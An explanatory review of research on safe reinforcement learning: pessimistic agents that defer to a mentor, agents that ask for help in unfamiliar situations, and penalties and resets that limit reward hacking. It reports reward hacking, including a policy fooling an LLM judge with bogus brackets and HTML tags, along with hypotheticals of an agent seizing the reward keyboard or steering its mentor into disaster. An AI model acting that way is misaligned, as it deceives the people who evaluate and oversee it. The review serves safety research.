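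The theorem covers only events that the action causes immediately. It covers releasing a pathogen that kills people months later if "taking an action that will probably kill people" is also an event within the computing limits. But predicting deaths may take far more computation than recognizing them.

Protection against an event also ends the first time it happens. If the mentor once takes a dangerous shortcut and rewards continue as normal, this refutes the gloomy model for that event, and the agent may then take the shortcut every day. Designers would have to rely on more specific events, such as "using the shortcut for the hundredth time," which take more bits to describe.

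The theorem can cover the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take. If a program can identify such actions within the limits, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes one. But it can still behave very differently from the mentor overall. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. They prove that, for any value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer running a suitable statistical test will eventually be 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

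This is compatible with the safety theorem, even though "the observer becomes 99% sure" is itself an unprecedented event, because the mentor can take the last step. The agent can bring the count of heads just short of the threshold and then defer, and the mentor's next fair flip may cross it. In a more serious case, the agent could lead a mentor into an unfamiliar situation where an ordinary-looking action is disastrous. Trusting the mentor therefore has to include trusting what the mentor would do in situations the agent has created.

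### How long the agent might keep deferring

In the forum post, Cohen said it wasn't clear how useful the agent would be when it was pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. Rohin Shah, summarizing the work for the Alignment Newsletter, went further and said that at such a β, the agent might always defer and so be of no use. He compared pessimism to penalties on an agent's impact on the world. In both cases, it is unclear whether a method that uses no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other approaches.

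Taken literally, "always" conflicts with the theorem, because the probability of deferring tends to zero for every β below 1. But deferring could take a very long time to become rare. Suppose a model matches the true world until step 5,000 and then predicts zero reward whatever anyone does. If the agent still keeps this model at step 5,000, every action has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent has to defer. The mentor acts, and the normal reward that follows rules out the model. But another model predicts zero reward from step 5,001, so the agent may have to defer again.

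Suppose the true model has a weight of 10%, and the gloomy model for step t has 1/t² of that weight. At step t, the gloomy models for that step and all later ones then have a combined weight of about 0.1/t. With β = 0.999999999, as in the 20-bit example, the agent can discard them only once their combined weight falls below one in a billion, so it must defer on every step up to about 100 million. Reducing the risk in that example from 1% to one in a million extends this period to about a trillion steps. The theorem's guarantee of independence may therefore be of little practical use, since a mentor may not be available for that many steps.

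Cohen's post suggests, as a partial answer, that a much lower β may prevent the most worrying behavior. Rewards might depend on how satisfied the human operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that believes the second hypothesis may try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses expects this to upset the operators, so the plan has a low worst-case value.

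If the operator-satisfaction model has a weight of 10%, a β of 0.9 is enough to keep it, because the discarded models together weigh less than 10%. At that β, the agent need not keep the gloomy models for individual steps. This makes a useful agent more plausible, but it protects against only one danger, and only if the benign hypothesis has enough weight and correctly predicts what would upset people. Cohen and Hutter describe the argument as motivation and ask for more rigor before anyone relies on it.

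### Whether it could outperform an imitator

An imitator could also match the mentor while asking for less and less help. The pessimistic agent is worth its extra complexity only if it does better, and the coin example is the paper's only proof that it can.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a moderately pessimistic agent should still have some advantage over people on realistic tasks. An agent with almost no pessimism would be close to optimal, and people are not, so some advantage should remain unless performance drops suddenly as β rises. They also suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen. A 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit those patterns.

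This remains informal because they know of only one stronger performance guarantee for agents in general environments, *asymptotic optimality*, and their other work shows that it rules out safe behavior. The 99% in their question is also far below the β in the 20-bit example, and an agent that needs 99.9999999% confidence could exploit far fewer patterns.

The safety theorem limits the advantage because it applies to good events as well as bad ones. If β is high enough to stop the agent from being the first to cause a particular kind of disaster, it also stops the agent from being the first to achieve a breakthrough that is equally easy to describe. The mentor would have to achieve it first. The agent could still choose more consistently among things that have happened before. Cohen accepts that a safe version might never become particularly superhuman.

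### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The pessimistic agent is also intractable, because it has to assign a weight to every world model and then plan against all the plausible ones. Cohen suggests replacing the minimum over plausible models with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. The search would have to be reliable, and if it failed, the safety theorem might no longer hold.

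*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian inference. The agent faces T situations in turn, each described by n numbers, and in each it either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances over all T steps. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for its overall probability to approach the mentor's as T grows, while it asks about a shrinking fraction of situations.

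They assume *local generalization* instead of a correct world model. This means that if the agent uses the mentor's answer from one situation in another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same response. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption holds only if the description places the two spots further apart. The difficulty is clear in text, where "delete the backup" and "don't delete the backup" look similar but call for opposite actions.

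Local generalization alone isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner that asks about a vanishing fraction of situations is almost certain to cause catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their construction divides the situations into many sections, each with its own safe action. Each mistake adds only a little risk, but the risks accumulate. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action adds a risk of about 0.000025 on average. A learner that asks only 1,000 times has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and gets about half of them wrong, which leaves it about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

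The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. Depending on the measure of simplicity, it may also assume that situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes actions and asks the mentor for help at random times. Before taking a proposed action, the agent checks the past situations in which it asked for help because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If none of them is similar enough to the current situation, it asks the mentor.

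The ordinary learner keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Their 2024 bound on the gap in the probability of avoiding catastrophe shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and their bound on queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic and other factors. The gap is the mentor's probability minus the agent's, so it is small whenever both probabilities are low. If the mentor avoids catastrophe 1% of the time and the agent 0.01%, the gap is under one percentage point. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's 2025 conference slides compare the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives a gap of 4.6 in this example.

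### Avoiding catastrophe and earning reward

A successor paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, begin with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, no agent can tell which is which. (The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026.)

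They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned on a separate run from the same start. If the mentor would have reached Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the full difference counts against the agent at every later step. This is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's comparison, which would measure the agent only against how well the mentor could do from Hell.

The new proof also changes the catastrophe bounds. The gap shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is slower than before, but the number of queries grows only like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 1 and 100 million steps, the agent asks the mentor at about a million random steps and treats anything more than 0.0001 away from the relevant past cases as unfamiliar. The ordinary learner makes roughly 100 mistakes times a factor for the complexity of the mentor's policy. Each mistake adds a risk of at most L/10,000, so the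 total added risk is at most about L/100 times the same factor.

Plaut and colleagues extend the result to reward by using the fact that the agent never observes the chances of catastrophe. Its behavior can't depend on them, so the bound holds simultaneously for every set of chances that satisfies local generalization. Some of these sets measure how the agent's actions change the probability of reaching particular states. An agent that does well on all of them reaches nearly the same states as the mentor and therefore earns nearly the same reward. This step requires the probabilities of moving between states to satisfy local generalization too. The average reward lost per step then also shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors.

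That rate becomes very slow when a situation takes many numbers to describe. The table shows the fraction of steps that need a query if every other factor in the bound equals 1.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Queries over a billion steps | Steps before queries fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 100 million |
| 10 | 39% | 10²² |
| 100 | 90% | 10²⁰² |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, the bounds are barely better than asking the mentor every time. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could help, because the agent wouldn't have to cover the whole space with queries. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it needs to measure distances between situations perfectly. That amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one is a major open problem.

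Their agent ignores rewards and learns only to imitate the mentor, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to surpass the mentor. Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019 for a finite number of states and hypotheses. According to Plaut and colleagues, her agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

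## What the constraints cost in exploration

Kosoy's agent needs a mentor who sometimes takes the best action. Similarly, reinforcement learning without a mentor needs a policy that sometimes produces good responses, because training can reinforce a response only after the policy has produced it. Keeping the policy close to the reference limits how often it produces good responses that are rare under the reference.

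Suppose the reference policy solves a hard math problem once in a million attempts. A training run that samples 250,000 answers to the problem has only a 22% chance of producing the solution. Even if it does and a checker rewards the solution, a density-ratio cap of 10 keeps the trained policy from solving the problem more than once in 100,000 attempts, however long training lasts. The cap limits an equally rare exploit to the same rate, so without it the policy could learn the solution more fully but could also learn the exploit.

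The constraints in other methods have different drawbacks. A large β in χPO penalizes good policies that differ from the reference, pessimistic selection can fail to take full advantage of a good reward model, and a cautious imitator takes up its demonstrators' time.

### Moving the reference

A designer can loosen the limit in stages with *reference resets*, which make the current policy the new reference after each round of training. Each round can then multiply the solution's probability by 10 again, so six rounds could make it certain. An exploit's probability can grow in the same way, because six rounds with a cap of 10 multiply to a cap of a million relative to the original reference.

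A chi-squared penalty weakens just as quickly. In the earlier example with β = 0.05, the one-in-a-million behavior has a probability of 0.002% after one round, 19% after four and 100% after five.

Each reset therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the proxy reward. Before accepting the new reference, the designer could have people or an independent verifier examine a sample of its responses, and keep the old reference if they find an exploit. The table shows how likely a random sample of 1,000 responses is to contain an exploit that grows as fast as the cap allows.

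| Rounds completed | Probability of the exploit | Chance that the sample contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |

Catching the exploit when it reaches 1% is probably soon enough if the exploit is padding summaries, but not if it is deleting files. The designer could catch it earlier by keeping the original model and examining the responses whose probabilities have grown most. After two rounds, 100,000 responses would contain about ten instances of the exploit, each with a density ratio of 100. But a real discovery would have the same ratio, so someone would still have to judge whether each response is an exploit or a discovery.

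### Resets and gradient regularization in language models

With a KL penalty, resets seem to add nothing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) shows that k rounds with penalty β have the same optimum as a single run with β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore end where one run at β = 0.06 does, with the one-in-a-million behavior at a probability of about 95%.

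Their experiments, which trained four small models to summarize online posts, gave different results. A large reward model served as the measure of true quality, and a smaller, learned one served as the proxy. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62% to 78% for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54% to 70% for the smallest Qwen model. A larger Pythia model gained eight percentage points, and a larger Qwen model did not improve. For the smaller Pythia model, neither a fixed β nor lowering β on a schedule matched the resets.

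Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path that training takes. The gradient measures how much the average reward changes when the network's weights change slightly. In each round, it grew at first, then shrank after the reward had leveled off. As it shrank, the proxy's predictions about the policy's current responses became more accurate, so the next round started where the proxy was more reliable.

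They then tried to get this effect directly with *gradient regularization*, which penalizes the squared length of the gradient. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where slightly different answers get very different scores. If true quality changes smoothly between similar answers, those jumps must be errors. Their proof of this connection assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't directly cover text.

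They compared the methods on general instructions from AlpacaFarm and grade-school math problems from GSM8K, using only Qwen 2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm rows give win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K rows give accuracy.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | KL with resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
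| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | not tested | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | not tested | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | not tested | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | not tested | 67.8% |

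With a rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and barely lowered the larger model's. With a language model as the judge, training without a penalty was disastrous for the larger model. In the smaller model's run, the policy learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge had the correct answers.

Gradient regularization came first in every row, but some of the comparisons are uneven. On the math tasks, Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so any bias it has would be counted as quality. Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the 1.5B AlpacaFarm experiment with two other reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty both times, but with the most accurate reward model,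 resets came first, at 42% against 40% for gradient regularization.

Gradient regularization doesn't limit the density ratio, so a rare solution can become common, but there is also no bound on how common a rare harm can become. The method targets only sharp peaks, so it may miss an exploit such as flattery, which works in thousands of phrasings and may earn a high reward over a wide, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor flat but incorrect regions, although they didn't observe this.

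### Penalizing only doubtful samples

Another approach applies the penalty only where the reward looks wrong. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this in *GARDO* for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They argue that a uniform KL penalty slows learning and discourages the model from finding images that the reference model rarely produces.

GARDO compares each image's rank under the proxy reward with its ranks under two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of its batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the others, its uncertainty score is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The KL penalty applies only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch. GARDO also resets the reference when the KL divergence passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps. It gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

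To test exploration, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it for ten or eleven. The table shows how often the model drew the right number.

| Method | Trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
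| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The stronger KL penalty clearly limited the model's learning. The weaker one slowed learning on the trained counts but made almost no difference for ten and eleven objects. GARDO also beat training without any penalty, so its advantage on ten objects can't come only from relaxing the penalty. The bonus for unusual images may explain part of that advantage.

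On a broader test of following instructions, GARDO and training without a penalty both reached a proxy score of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for a uniform penalty with β = 0.01. The original model's images scored 9.7 on HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training. Images scored 6.7 after training without a penalty, 9.3 with GARDO and 10.2 with the uniform penalty. GARDO avoided most of the drop in this score, but the uniform penalty scored highest. He and colleagues also report improvements on other measures, but two of these use the same reward models that GARDO uses to detect uncertainty.

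Those extra reward models provide information that a divergence lacks, so GARDO can treat an exploit differently from a discovery with the same probability. It still misses exploits that all three models score highly, and it penalizes a real discovery if only the proxy scores it highly.

### Collecting labels where the policy goes

A designer can instead have people label the new responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses the same Cauchy–Schwarz bound that underlies χPO, but measures coverage relative to the reward model's training data, which new labels can change.

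In the earlier example, the policy produces an overrated one-in-a-million behavior half the time, and the bound multiplies the reward model's error by 500. If half of the reward model's training responses came from this policy instead, no density ratio could exceed 2, and the multiplier would be at most 1.41. About a quarter of the responses would then show the behavior, so 1,000 labeled responses would include about 250 examples of it. Retraining on those labels could correct the error, or confirm that the high score is right.

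This would let a discovery spread without letting an exploit spread as freely. But as Ackermann and colleagues point out, repeatedly updating the reward model can be costly. Annotators also have to recognize the exploit, and they can't label a behavior until the policy has produced it. That is acceptable for a bad summary that only an annotator reads, but not for an action with irreversible effects.

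### Optimism and pessimism

Whether new labels will arrive also determines how an algorithm should treat uncertainty. Suppose a familiar answer has a reward of 0.6, and the data are consistent with a reward anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 for an unfamiliar one. An optimistic algorithm scores the unfamiliar answer at 0.8 and tries it. If the answer is bad, the next labels lower its score, and the algorithm stops choosing it after only a few trials. A pessimistic algorithm scores the unfamiliar answer at 0.2, so it never tries that answer or learns whether it is better than the familiar one.

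With fixed data, an optimistic learner can't correct its overestimate of an answer, so that answer ends up in the final policy. Pessimism avoids this by staying with answers the data support. This protection has limits, which *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) calculates for problems where a learner chooses among a fixed set of options. In the worst case, if the coverage coefficient of the best policy is ten times larger, any offline algorithm needs about ten times as much data to reach the same accuracy, while an online learner can collect the missing data itself.

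Optimistic exploration relies on the learner being able to recover from a bad trial. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one untried action leads to low reward forever, an optimistic agent could take that action on its first step and never recover.

### Online learning with other divergences

In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze online learning with *f-divergences*, the family of penalties that average a convex function of the density ratio under the reference policy. They prove bounds for two ways of choosing which responses to show annotators.

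Their optimistic method repeats four steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and ask which is better.
2. Fit a reward model to all the comparisons so far.
3. Add a bonus to each response's reward, based on how much the reward models that still fit the data could disagree about it.
4. Switch to the best policy for the increased reward, including the divergence penalty.

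The regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds, grows only like log T. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million roughly doubles the bound, so the average shortfall per round becomes about 500 times smaller.

Calculating the bonus can take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues also propose a method without one. It samples a response more often when a small error in the estimated reward would change the response's probability a lot. Sometimes it also draws one response from a version of this distribution that favors high estimated rewards and another from a version that favors low ones, in case the estimates are badly wrong. The policy's shortfall then shrinks like 1/T, but they prove this only in the limit of many rounds.

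Both results cover the usual KL penalty, KL with the two policies swapped (*forward KL*), Jensen–Shannon divergence, and chi-squared combined with KL. Pure chi-squared and total variation don't meet the conditions of the proof. The bounds for chi-squared combined with KL have smaller constants than those for KL alone, and the bounds for forward KL have larger ones. In simulations with ten possible responses, the combined penalty also led to a smaller shortfall than KL alone did.

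Wu and colleagues measure regret against the best policy under the same penalty, so a regret bound proportional to 1/β doesn't show that a stronger penalty helps learning. As β grows, the best policy approaches the reference, which the learner already has. In the math example, the optimal policy under their combined penalty with β = 0.05 finds the solution about once in 100,000 attempts, the same as under the ratio cap of 10, so a learner could have no regret and still almost never solve the problem. (They omit the factor of one half from chi-squared, so their penalty is stronger than χPO's.)

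The sampling method without a bonus also rarely samples such solutions. With the combined penalty, it draws the solution at most about four times in a million, even when its reward estimate is correct, if most other responses stay near their reference probabilities.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds where a KL penalty starts to make learning easier in this sense. With K options and T rounds, the threshold is about β = √(K/T), which is 0.01 for 100 options and a million rounds. When β is below this threshold, worst-case regret is on the order of √(KT), or 10,000 in this example, which is about the same as with no penalty. When β is above it, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

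A KL penalty can make deliberate optimism or pessimism unnecessary, at least for these growth rates. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that using the estimated reward without adjustment achieves the same rates as earlier optimistic methods online and pessimistic methods on fixed data. One reason is that the KL solution never rules out a response, so the policy keeps exploring a little, by an amount that depends on β. For rewards between 0 and 1, a response keeps at least 37% of its reference probability when β is 1, but the guaranteed fraction is only one in 485 million when β is 0.05.

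### Current training practice

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty from reasoning training rather than strengthening it. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on two open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, as examples. The developers of Kimi K2, another open model from 2025, kept the penalty to make training more stable.

Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. When a rule can check the final answer, developers also have less reason to fear that the policy will exploit the reward, though the checker can still accept wrong answers. The GSM8K results are consistent with this reasoning.

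Their overview of alternatives to the KL penalty doesn't name any developer that uses a chi-squared penalty or a pessimistic reference in a production model. It covers only a few published reports, so it provides little evidence about what other companies do.
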